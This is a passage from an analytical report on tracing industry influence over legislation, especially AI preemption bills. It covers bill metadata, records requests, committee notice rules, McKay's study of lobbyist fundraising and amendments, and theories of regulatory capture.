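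House aides who take a privately funded trip must report it within 15 days of returning, and the reports are public. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes one such trip. In late May 2026, the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The institute is an arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that lobbies for preemption. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, someone from the majority whip's office, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force. Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft with its three-year ban on state AI laws, and the trade group praised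 it.

The timing is weak evidence that anyone on the trip shaped the text. Four days is too little time to write 269 pages, the draft was already circulating by June 2, and Obernolte had been working towards a preemption deal for months. The aides described above worked for a committee and for other members, not for the two sponsors. Some of the committee's counsels may well have commented on the draft, but that would have been part of their job even without the trip.

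To connect the trip to a clause, an investigator would need versions of the clause from before and after the trip, a change between them that a host company had requested, and an aide who both traveled and worked on that passage. Without those, the trip is evidence only of access. It shows which aides the companies thought were worth flying to Texas. Those aides may have come home more sympathetic to the industry or better informed about it, and either could affect the amendments they write later.

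### File properties

In March 2015 Senators Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill to overhaul the main federal law on toxic chemicals. Udall's office had circulated a draft as a Microsoft Word document. Hearst Newspapers found that the file's "advanced properties" listed the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, as the company of origin (McCumber 2015, *Questions Raised on Authorship of Chemicals Bill*). Senator Barbara Boxer of California, who had a rival bill, said this made it clear that the council had produced the final draft, according to The Hill's *Boxer*.

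Udall's office said that it had created the file and that the council had saved it and sent it back, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Authorship of chemicals bill questioned*. The Environmental Defense Fund, which supported the bill, accused Boxer of singling out the one draft with the council's input. In *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill*, a statement in the Congressional Record, Udall (2016) said that Senate offices had sent drafts to environmental groups, trial lawyers, industry, state officials and the Environmental Protection Agency for more than three years. Udall also quoted Eric Lipton, a Times reporter who had seen a lobbyist's draft before, when he co-wrote the paper's story about Citigroup. Lipton had looked into the allegation and written that "lots of players, including enviros" had submitted drafts with changes.

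The file properties were good evidence that the council had handled the document, and Udall's office did not deny that it had. But the properties could not show which sentences the council had changed. Identifying those changes would require comparing the file with both the version Udall's office sent out and the bill the senators introduced.

The footers of the FRONTIER Act are even weaker evidence. The House's legislative counsel prints a similar file path on the bills it prepares for any member, so Obernolte's name there identifies the client, not the writer. The cross-references contain stray letters from an earlier version whose definitions were lettered. Each letter still leads to the right definition, so that version must have had the same definitions in the same order. This suggests that somebody changed the format late, after the list was settled.

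The mismatch shows that the text was redrafted, but not who did it. SB 53 labels its definitions with letters, and the federal bill borrows from SB 53, so an outside group may have started with California's text and sent its version to Congress. But many statutes and contracts label their definitions this way, and an aide, a House lawyer or a lobbyist could have written the earlier version.

### Requesting records

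The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a request about a federal bill has to go to an agency that commented on it, or to state officials who dealt with the same company on a similar bill. State rules on legislators' emails vary, and an answer can take months.

Records requests can find what a search of public testimony would miss. In 2015 Jeff Morris, a Washington state representative, introduced a bill to protect people's fingerprints, face scans and voice recordings. A version became law in 2017. Emails that Reuters obtained this way showed that lobbyists for Amazon and other companies had persuaded lawmakers to insert their alternative language, often verbatim. Amazon never took a public position on the bill, so the hearing records show opposition from trade groups it funded but not Amazon's own role.

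Reuters also had hundreds of internal Amazon documents, in which the company's policy team wrote that the law would have "little, if any, direct impact" on its practices. Amazon said Reuters had relied on early, incomplete drafts. Company documents may also overstate lobbyists' success, because lobbyists want their managers to believe that they win. The emails are better evidence because they show lobbyists sending the wording to lawmakers.

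Emails can also document copying. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, emailed the Goldwater Institute's model bill on campus speech to the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers and asked for a bill "drafted as stated". Anyone who knew only that nonpartisan lawyers had prepared the bill would have been misled about its origin.

### Asking the sponsor

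Calling the sponsor costs less than filing a records request, but it is more useful after the other steps, when the caller can show the sponsor two matching passages. For the 2019 investigation, reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half said they knew they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty said they did not know the source or had written at least part of the bill, and five insisted the work was their own despite several nearly identical passages.

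Some of these sponsors may have believed what they said. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, but was the main sponsor of only one. Pennsylvania House members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author. After learning more about two of the bills, Murt said he would reconsider his support. It is better to ask the main sponsor who sent the text and what they changed.

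Virginia state senator David Marsden, a Democrat, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted the privacy bill the state passed in 2021, and he named the lobbyist who gave him the text, Meade Spotts. He said Amazon came to him because he had helped it pass an earlier bill it had drafted, on small delivery vehicles, and the company was "surprised how easy that went". The privacy law lets companies build marketing profiles from people's searches and prevents consumers from suing over violations. Amazon did not comment on the drafting, but said it supported the privacy bill because it gave businesses certainty and protected consumers' data.

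Marsden also said he had taken advice from an expert at the Future of Privacy Forum, to whom Amazon had referred him as a neutral resource. Amazon helped fund the group and had budgeted $100,000 for it in 2018. The expert said the group was independent and had more than 200 donors, and Marsden said Amazon had told him about the funding. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said nobody had consulted consumer advocates, who learned of the bill only shortly before it passed.

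*Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, concluded that the technology industry had heavily shaped many state privacy laws, not only Virginia's. The Virginia case is stronger evidence than most because the sponsor himself named the author. Marsden called the law a compromise between corporate and consumer interests. To test that, a reader would need to compare the text that Spotts handed over with the law that Virginia enacted.

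## When new text enters a bill unseen

Comparing versions of a bill shows when a clause first appeared, but legislators may already have voted on it by then. Notice rules are meant to prevent this by setting a minimum time between publishing a text and voting on it. But each rule covers only certain stages, so someone who wants to avoid scrutiny can add wording at another stage. They can also get the rule waived.

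### The chair's text

A House committee usually starts its markup from a text the chair's staff prepared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a markup may not begin before the third day after the chair announces it, and the chair must post the text online at least 24 hours ahead. The chair can shorten the three days for "good cause" if the ranking member agrees, or the committee can vote to do so. The chair then has to post the text only when announcing the meeting. The Rules Committee is exempt from these requirements. Many committees have stricter rules, but a member usually cannot object on the House floor that a committee broke one, because the House leaves committees to interpret their own rules.

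*Information Control* (Curry, 2011), a dissertation based partly on 30 interviews with members and staff, describes how two House committees handled their drafts shortly before the House adopted the 24-hour rule in 2011. In 2007 and 2008, the Energy and Commerce Committee did not require any advance release of bill text, while the science committee promised 48 hours "to the maximum extent practicable". These two committees now have the FRONTIER Act. One staffer told Curry that members received a science committee bill, written after an oil spill, 15 hours before the markup. Amendments were due 24 hours before the markup, so the deadline had passed before members received the text.

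On other committees, aides could read a draft in the committee's office the day before but could not take it away. Staff marked each copy with the name of the office it was for, so they would know who had kept one.

Curry found that leaders restricted information most deliberately when they wanted to pass a priority bill or thought outside groups might strongly influence it. So committees often hide a draft to keep lobbyists away from it. But a lobbyist whose client supplied a definition already knows what it says, while competitors and consumer groups do not.

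### Substitutes and agreed packages

The House's 24-hour rule covers the text that a committee is going to mark up but not amendments, though some committees require members to file these early. This gap matters most for a substitute amendment, which can replace a bill's entire text, as Davis and Rybicki (2025) explain in *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives*. A chair could post a bill on Monday and offer a substitute on Tuesday with a new definition on page 90. Many chairs release their substitutes early, but they don't have to unless the committee's rules require it.

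Committee leaders also collect amendments that both parties accept and put them to a single vote, as an "en bloc" amendment in the House or a "manager's package" in the Senate. This saves hours of debate. A member can ask to remove an item, but has to notice it first. On the Senate floor, leaders often pass a package by unanimous consent after asking every office for objections, sometimes giving them only a few hours to reply. An office where nobody follows AI is unlikely to object to a changed threshold.

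When a Senate committee marks up a draft that nobody has introduced yet, it puts the adopted amendments into the text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate*. It can then be hard to tell which words came from an amendment. If the Senate has referred a bill to the committee, however, the committee has to report its amendments alongside the original.

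### Voting on a summary

Members of the Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for taxes and much of health policy, debate and amend a plain-English description of a bill, called a "chairman's mark", rather than its legal text. The description is converted to legal text on the way to the floor, according to Roll Call's *A Tax Bill in Plain English?* (2017). The committee was still using this practice in July 2026, when it announced a markup of the Chairman's Mark of the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act.

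In September 2009, while the Senate Finance Committee was working on health reform, Senator Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican, proposed that it publish the legal text 72 hours before voting. Senator Kent Conrad, a Democrat, replied that less than 5% of Americans would understand it. He recalled a former member, Lloyd Bentsen, telling him that the committee worked in plain English because members needed to know what a bill would do. Jon Kyl, a senior Republican, added that the tax code is very hard to amend line by line in a meeting. The committee's *Results of Executive Session* (2009) records that Bunning's proposal failed 12 to 11, with one Democrat, Blanche Lincoln, voting for it. The committee then approved an alternative from its chair, Max Baucus, by 13 to 10.

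A summary is a poor guide to a clause whose effect depends on one word, though Conrad was right that it is the better guide to a tax rate or a subsidy. A fair summary of the savings clause in the House's 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have listed its three conditions, but few readers would have asked whether "and" or "or" joined them. When a committee votes on a mark, that word may not have been written yet.

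The mark can also change during the markup. In 2017 the committee released a revised mark of its tax bill late on a Tuesday, after two days of debate. According to The Tax Adviser's *Senate Finance Committee modifies tax reform proposal* (2017), the new version made almost all the changes for individuals expire after 2025. In 2009 Baucus revised his mark before debate on amendments had properly begun. An amendment by Senator Orrin Hatch would have let states decide whether to require people to buy insurance. The committee's record for the first day lists it as accepted in the revision and then struck from it, and shows no vote on either step.

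### Who got amendments in 2009

The same markup produced some of the best evidence on how lobbyists get wording into bills. Senators filed 564 amendments, and the committee worked past 2 a.m. to finish them, according to PBS NewsHour's *Key Committee Wraps Up Debate on Health Reform* (2009). McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, used the written comments that nearly 900 interest groups had made while lobbying the committee. McKay worked in three steps:

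1. Record what each group asked for in its letter.
2. Look for those requests in the senators' amendments, partly with the kind of software that detects plagiarism. Some letters and amendments contained identical language, according to *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), an earlier article on the same data.
3. Link each group to the campaign money that its lobbyists and its PAC gave to the committee's senators, and to the fundraising events they hosted.

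This allows a comparison of pairs, each made up of one group and one senator. With 866 groups and 23 senators there are almost 20,000 possible pairs. For each, the question is whether a senator who received the group's money was more likely to propose something the group had asked for. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* gives these results:

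| Measure | Groups that gave to committee members | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests met in the chairman's mark | 41% | 22% |
| Share of requests met in the committee's final report | 43% | 26% |
| Predicted chance of getting a requested amendment | 26% | 7% |

Fundraisers seemed to matter as well. When a group or its lobbyist hosted one for a senator, the odds that the senator offered an amendment the group wanted were at least three and a half times as high. Because odds differ from chances, a request with a 5% chance without a fundraiser would have about a 16% chance if its odds were 3.5 times as high.

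*Stealth Lobbying* (McKay 2022) explains this pattern by proposing that money matters most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit to a group without attracting bad publicity. A small committee amendment fits that description much better than a vote on the whole bill. Consistent with this, contributions were more closely linked to results at the amendment stage than in public votes and floor debate.

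The evidence against exchange is mostly about votes, but McKay looked at amendments. Contributions also had a larger effect on whether a proposal was adopted when legislators showed no strong preference. The subsidy model predicts the opposite, since free help should achieve the most with the strongest allies. Some of what lobbyists received for their contributions therefore does look like a trade.

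The timing of the donations supports the same conclusion. Before the November 2008 election, health lobbyists gave about $21,000 a week to senators on the two committees that would write the bill. During the debate, they gave those senators about $39,000 a week, while their gifts to other senators fell from $44,500 to $37,000 a week. Lobbyists who only wanted to help their favorite candidates win would have had less reason to shift their donations to members of those committees while the committees were writing the bill.

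The design cannot show that the money caused the amendments. Groups may raise money for senators who already agree with them and would have offered the amendment anyway. Matching text shows that a senator used a group's words, but a senator who accepts drafting help would use them even without a donation. Letters also omit whatever lobbyists asked for in meetings. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need something close to an experiment, such as a rule that suddenly stopped some lobbyists from donating.

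The table also doesn't explain the gap between donors and other groups, which was 19 percentage points in the chairman's mark and 17 in the final report. The gap existed before the committee voted on any amendments, so somebody who watched only the amendments would have missed most of it. Donors may have influenced the mark, or their requests may have been closer to what Baucus already wanted.

Getting an amendment introduced is only a modest success, since most of the small, innocuous-looking amendments linked to money never reached the bill. But McKay finds in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* that amendments lobby groups supported were twice as likely as others to end up in the law. The political scientist Michael Munger, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, finds the link between fundraisers and legislation persuasive but thinks lobbying money has little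 net effect on policy, because each side's spending offsets the other's. That is plausible for a bill's main provisions but less so for a clause that only one company has noticed, since nobody is spending money against it.

### On the floor

House rules require 72 hours between the release of a bill or conference report and its consideration. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The “72-Hour Rule”)* explains that leaders can waive the requirement. Before a major bill comes up, the Rules Committee writes a resolution setting the terms of debate. Curry found that this resolution, which a simple majority can pass, usually waives almost every objection to considering the bill. The resolution can also amend the bill, in which case members adopt the changes when they adopt the resolution, without a separate vote.

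In February 2009, House and Senate negotiators filed the final text of the economic stimulus bill at about 10:30 p.m. It had 1,100 pages and was more than 60,000 words longer than the version the House had passed about two weeks earlier. Debate began about 13 hours later. Curry calculated that reading the text at 200 words per minute would have taken 14.5 hours. The House passed the bill that afternoon, with only seven Democrats opposed.

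*Legislating in the Dark* (Curry 2015) argues that this is an ordinary way for leaders to exercise power. Members without time to study a bill rely on their leaders' account of it, which can emphasize some provisions and bury others. In a 2022 interview with Kosar, *Are Members of the House of Representatives Legislating in the Dark?*, Curry added that Congress's own researchers often cannot finish studying a proposal before it passes. In *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, he also doubts that more time would be enough, because most members lack the technical knowledge to understand a bill's implications even when they read it.

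California has a stronger rule. In 2016 its voters approved Proposition 54, which amended the state constitution to bar the legislature from passing a bill until its final text has been online for 72 hours. Only a governor's written statement about an emergency can shorten the wait. But the rule does not apply to committee votes. The appropriations committees deal with hundreds of bills in a few fast hearings, where they can announce that a bill will pass "as amended" before the public has seen the amendment. Legislators can also still replace a bill with one on a different subject, known as "gut and amend", if they post the new text 72 hours before the final vote.

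### Between the chambers

When the House and Senate appoint a conference committee, its members are supposed to settle only the differences between the two bills. They may not add a subject that neither chamber approved, and their report has to be public for 48 hours before the Senate votes, unless 60 senators waive the requirement. Leaders now often skip the conference and negotiate privately, where these limits don't apply. They then put the result into a new bill or amendment and ask each chamber to pass it.

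State conference committees offer the same opportunity. In September 2026 the Massachusetts legislature was considering an economic development bill in which the Senate had required AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic and safety groups supported the AI language, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. The Secure AI Project wrote to the conference committee in support, and OpenAI's executives told lawmakers to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois instead. In conference, a few negotiators could change "four months" to "one year", and the other members would have to accept or reject the whole bill.

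### Bills inside other bills

Many provisions become law inside a bill about something else. In 2020 the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson used text comparison to find what they called "hitchhikers", bills that Congress enacted as parts of other bills. They found that more Senate bills became law as parts of House bills than on their own. When hitchhikers were counted, Congress also looked more productive and less partisan, and success looked more evenly spread between leaders and ordinary members.

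Not every insertion is a trick, since a junior senator with a sensible bill may have no other way to pass it. But the method counts only text from bills that members had already introduced, which somebody could have read beforehand. It would miss the more worrying kind of insertion, wording that had never appeared in any bill.

Even a public bill can become law without most of the usual steps. The CLOUD Act, introduced in February 2018, lets American investigators demand data that US companies store abroad and gives the companies a way to contest some demands. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft endorsed it, as did the Justice Department, while civil liberties groups objected. No committee marked it up, and six weeks after its introduction it became law as part of a spending bill of more than 2,200 pages, which the House passed the day after the text was released.

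#### Preemption in the defense bill

Senators use the annual defense authorization for all kinds of purposes because Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years. Amendments to the 2025 Senate bill included requirements for the military to buy organic food and American-made disposable tableware, according to the National Taxpayers Union (2025).

On November 17, 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering using the bill to preempt state AI laws, Alvarez writes. Trump publicly backed preemption the next day. Both chambers had already passed versions without such a clause, so negotiators would have added it in the final private talks, after the last opportunity to amend it. Supporters did not publish text for opponents to analyze.

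Preemption was still a priority for the AI industry, and one of its arguments appeared in a draft executive order dated November 19. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published the draft in full. The order would have created a task force to challenge state laws, partly on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce. Transformer pointed out that this argument closely resembled one the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The resemblance is evidence that the administration knew the argument, but lawyers had been making versions of it for years.

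Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed putting preemption in the defense bill, as did many state attorneys general. The compromise text that negotiators released in early December left preemption out, and Trump signed his executive order four days later.

Opponents defeated this attempt without help from a notice rule. They won because reporters learned of the plan weeks before the final bill was released and because a national ban on state laws was easy to explain. A changed definition deep in the bill would probably not have received such publicity. The final bill had more than 3,000 pages, and the House voted on it three days after its release. If the clause had been included, members could have read it but could have removed it only by voting down the defense bill.

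### After the legislature has voted

New York's constitution requires a bill to be on legislators' desks in final form for three days before they vote, unless the governor certifies that the matter is urgent. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session. The governor's staff and the sponsors negotiate these in private, and no rule requires them to publish drafts.

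The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, wrote to legislators in June, arguing that the bill was unworkable. In December more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it unchanged. Her first proposal instead replaced nearly all of the text with language from California's SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back some of their provisions before she signed the bill that month, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in early 2026.

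| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
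| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the bill's most demanding provision, and it was removed without a public vote on removing it. The public record doesn't show that a company asked for the California text. Hochul could have wanted consistency between two large states for its own sake, a reasonable aim, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result. But the change clearly gave opponents of the June bill much of what they wanted. Legislators who had voted for that bill then had to accept the weaker version or risk having no settled law.

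Other states do this more openly. Virginia's governor can return a bill with specific amendments, which are public, and the legislature votes on them.

### Do open meetings help the public or lobbyists?

Until the 1970s, congressional committees wrote most bills in closed meetings, and the House did not record how individual members voted on most floor amendments. A 1970 law let members demand recorded votes on amendments. The House opened most markups in 1973, and the Senate did so in 1975. Reformers expected legislators to find it harder to do favors for an industry in public.

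James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argue in a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Dark Side of Sunlight", that the reforms mainly helped lobbyists. They compare the change to abolishing the secret ballot, which prevents people who buy votes from checking that the voter delivered. In an open markup, which ordinary voters do not attend, a lobbyist can see whether a senator offered the promised amendment and fought for it.

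This would help with the problem that nobody can enforce an exchange of money for legislative help. A legislator who takes the money and does nothing can expect no fundraiser next time. Closed meetings have also sometimes produced bills that industries disliked. In 1986 the Finance Committee's chair, Bob Packwood, worked out a tax reform in private that removed many special tax breaks, and the committee approved it 20 to 0.

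The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Lobbying did grow quickly after the reforms, but Congress had also passed major new laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, which gave companies more to lobby about. Changes to campaign finance law in the same decade also encouraged them to form PACs. We cannot separate these causes by timing alone. The 1986 bill is only one case, and the stimulus and the RAISE Act show that private negotiations can also leave the public less informed about provisions it might have defended.

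McKay's findings support parts of both arguments. As the reformers would expect, the link with money was strongest at a stage that few people followed. But the amendments were public, and the committee's results list their sponsors by name, so a donor could easily check who had sponsored the ones it wanted. The favors seem to have depended on voters not looking at the amendments, and publishing a document does not ensure that voters will read it.

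The secret-ballot argument, however, applies only to open negotiations, not to published text. A lobbyist who supplied a clause will recognize it as soon as the bill becomes law, if not before, so publishing it before the vote mainly helps everyone else. The Blackburn-Cruz compromise on the moratorium lasted only a day once lawyers could read its wording. A committee could bargain in private and still publish the agreed legal text several days before it votes.

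Different rules would help at different points:

| Where text enters | Rule that would help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's text | 72 hours' notice, with changes from the last public version marked | Clauses that no outsider understands in time |
| Substitute amendment | The same notice as for the original bill | Small amendments offered on the day |
| Agreed package | A list of items with each sponsor's name and a sentence on its effect | Items with a misleading description |
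| Plain-English mark | A second committee vote once the legal text exists | Changes made later, on the floor |
| Must-pass bill | A separate vote on any provision that no committee has marked up | Provisions that most members support |
| Talks between chambers | The conference committee's limits on new subjects, applied to informal talks | New wording on subjects already in either bill |
| Governor's request | Publication of the requested text before signing | Veto threats made in private |

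Most of these would fail in the House if a majority could still waive them in the resolution that sets the terms of debate. Requiring a two-thirds vote for a waiver would probably do more than any single new notice period. It would also let the minority party delay urgent bills, so it would need an emergency exception like California's. But three days' notice is useful only if someone competent reads the text. For a clause on AI, that person may have to be an outside lawyer, because few congressional offices employ one who knows the subject.

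## Telling capture from useful expertise

A reader who traces a clause to a company still has to decide whether the clause is good. Cryptocurrency firms were right that the 2021 definition of "broker" was too broad, and Google had good grounds to complain that Michigan's definition of "motor vehicle manufacturer" was too narrow. Advocacy groups can also write clauses that fail or backfire. A company's authorship is a reason to read a clause more carefully, but whether the clause is good depends on what it does.

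### What would prove capture

Critics often infer capture from the fact that an industry benefited. That is too quick, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. A defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
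3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

An industry's motive to capture a regulator is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss apply this caution to an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission the act had created would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected.

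Hardly any real case passes this test. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to airline routes until Congress abolished it. Even there, they call the proof that airlines caused the policy "elusive". The New Rambler's review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. The definition also requires policy to move "consistently or repeatedly" in the industry's favor, so one clause would rarely be enough. But a legislator can vote to strike a bad clause on much less evidence, because the vote does not convict anyone.

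In the older theory of capture, associated with the economist George Stigler, companies obtain regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules that the public interest calls for. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. The equivalent in an AI bill would be a clause that replaces state duties with weaker federal ones or with none.

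They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the regulation's benefits but not eliminated them. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. If so, the usual remedy for a clause that favors the industry is to fix the clause and keep the bill.

### Four questions for an edit

For a single change to a bill, the standard of proof can be turned into four questions:

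1. What problem does the change fix?
2. Would a neutral expert fix it this way?
3. Who loses, and were they heard?
4. Could a narrower fix do?

A good answer to question 1 identifies someone the old text would have hurt, which a general complaint like "The bill is burdensome" does not do. If the answer is that a ten-person firm that adapts a downloaded model would owe an audit, an aide can check that claim against the definitions.

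Question 4 is useful because a company with a genuine complaint may ask for much more than is needed to resolve it. Suppose a developer says one accident would force it to file four reports, one with the Commerce Department and three with states. Congress could tell the states to accept a copy of the federal report, or it could ban state reporting rules. Either would end the duplication, but the ban would also stop states from requiring any information the federal form omits.

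The people harmed by a weaker safety rule are often future accident victims, who cannot hire a lobbyist or come to a hearing. So for question 3, it helps to find out whether any group that might speak for them saw the wording in time to object.

Question 2 is the hardest to answer for AI because neutral experts are scarce. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that legislators who know the limits of their own knowledge turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Academics are not always an alternative, since *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most computer science faculty have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Governor Newsom appointed an expert group on AI policy in 2024, and one of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had written a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's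 book on capture. Anthropic has since named him its chief global affairs officer, which shows how small the field is, though not that his earlier advice was slanted.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer describes a cryptocurrency exchange that sent Congress witnesses who had fought cybercrime as senior officials. The witnesses mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. An aide in that position can ask a second expert with opposing interests. A definition is probably flawed if the company's engineer and the company's critic both think so.

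### How much lobbying achieves

Stories about successful lobbying are a poor guide to how often it succeeds, because reporters rarely write about the failures. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by sampling at random. The researchers drew organizations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name their most recent federal issue. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some famous and some very obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

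Money was a poor predictor of lobbying success. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. No measure of a group's own resources had a correlation as high as 0.1 with its success. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Allies in government, especially committee chairs and senior agency officials, were a better predictor than money. This fits the subsidy model, in which lobbyists need a willing legislator to work with.

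Baumgartner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak link between money and policy outcomes. Rich groups often join coalitions with poor ones, so money is spread across both sides. And when one side looks likely to win, its opponents mobilize. Defenders of existing policy also have a built-in advantage. This helps AI companies in Congress, which still has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but hurts them when they ask Congress to override existing state laws.

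These results may not apply directly to definitions and savings clauses. The study scored whether each side got what it wanted on an issue, so a company that failed to stop a bill but won a valuable exemption might count as a loser. The best evidence that money works comes from narrow benefits such as earmarks and tax loopholes, according to Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014). A definition that exempts one company looks more like a tax loophole than a national debate. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page also reached a much less reassuring conclusion in a study of policy outcomes over two decades. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to explain the conflict.

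On 17 of the 98 issues only one side was active, and that side usually failed, which goes against the idea that companies do best when nobody is watching. But many of these sides were trying to get a new subject onto the agenda and failed because nobody else was interested. A lobbyist who wants to change a definition in a bill that is already moving does not need anyone else's interest.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about AI policy with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They interviewed nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on such models. Interviewees' worries were mostly about weak or absent rules, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition. Asked how companies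 exert influence, interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), direct advocacy (13) and influence over academia (10). The sample is small, and the interviews predate any state law on frontier models, so they are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

Since then the industry has lost some large fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on March 4, 2026. Two months later it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported. Lamont had resisted AI bills in 2024 and 2025 that never became law, but he signed SB 5. We can't tell from a failed veto request what companies had already won while legislators were writing the bill.

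### Companies on opposite sides

AI companies often disagree with one another, and safety groups write bills too. Three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill also called for yearly outside audits and incident reports to the attorney general. The sponsors also had interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained business from the audits. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

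Companies changed the bill considerably. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted much of this in August 2024. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in 2025 after the amendments narrowed its definitions.

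By 2026 the two companies were often on opposite sides in the states:

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Critical, then cautiously favorable | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Supported, then rejected its liability shield | Opposed | Legislature passed SB 315 instead |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | Enacted |
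| Massachusetts AI provisions (2026) | Opposed | Supported | In conference in September |

Anthropic has generally backed state bills that go a step beyond existing law. OpenAI has preferred that states copy one another's laws, and told Massachusetts lawmakers that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS. But OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would have canceled some kinds of state rules the company had supported.

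The rest of the industry was also divided. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously in May 2026, even though trade groups and the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that an arm of another political group the firm backs endorsed the bill after it passed. Legislators should be more careful with clauses that every company likes, because no rival has a reason to point out their flaws.

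### Are safety rules themselves a form of capture?

Some critics think safety laws are the real case of capture. They often compare these laws to American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because legal competitors had to close. In this account, safety groups are the Baptists and leading AI companies are the bootleggers. The R Street Institute argues that the moral campaigners focus lawmakers on harms, which lets companies shape the resulting rules to raise rivals' costs. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

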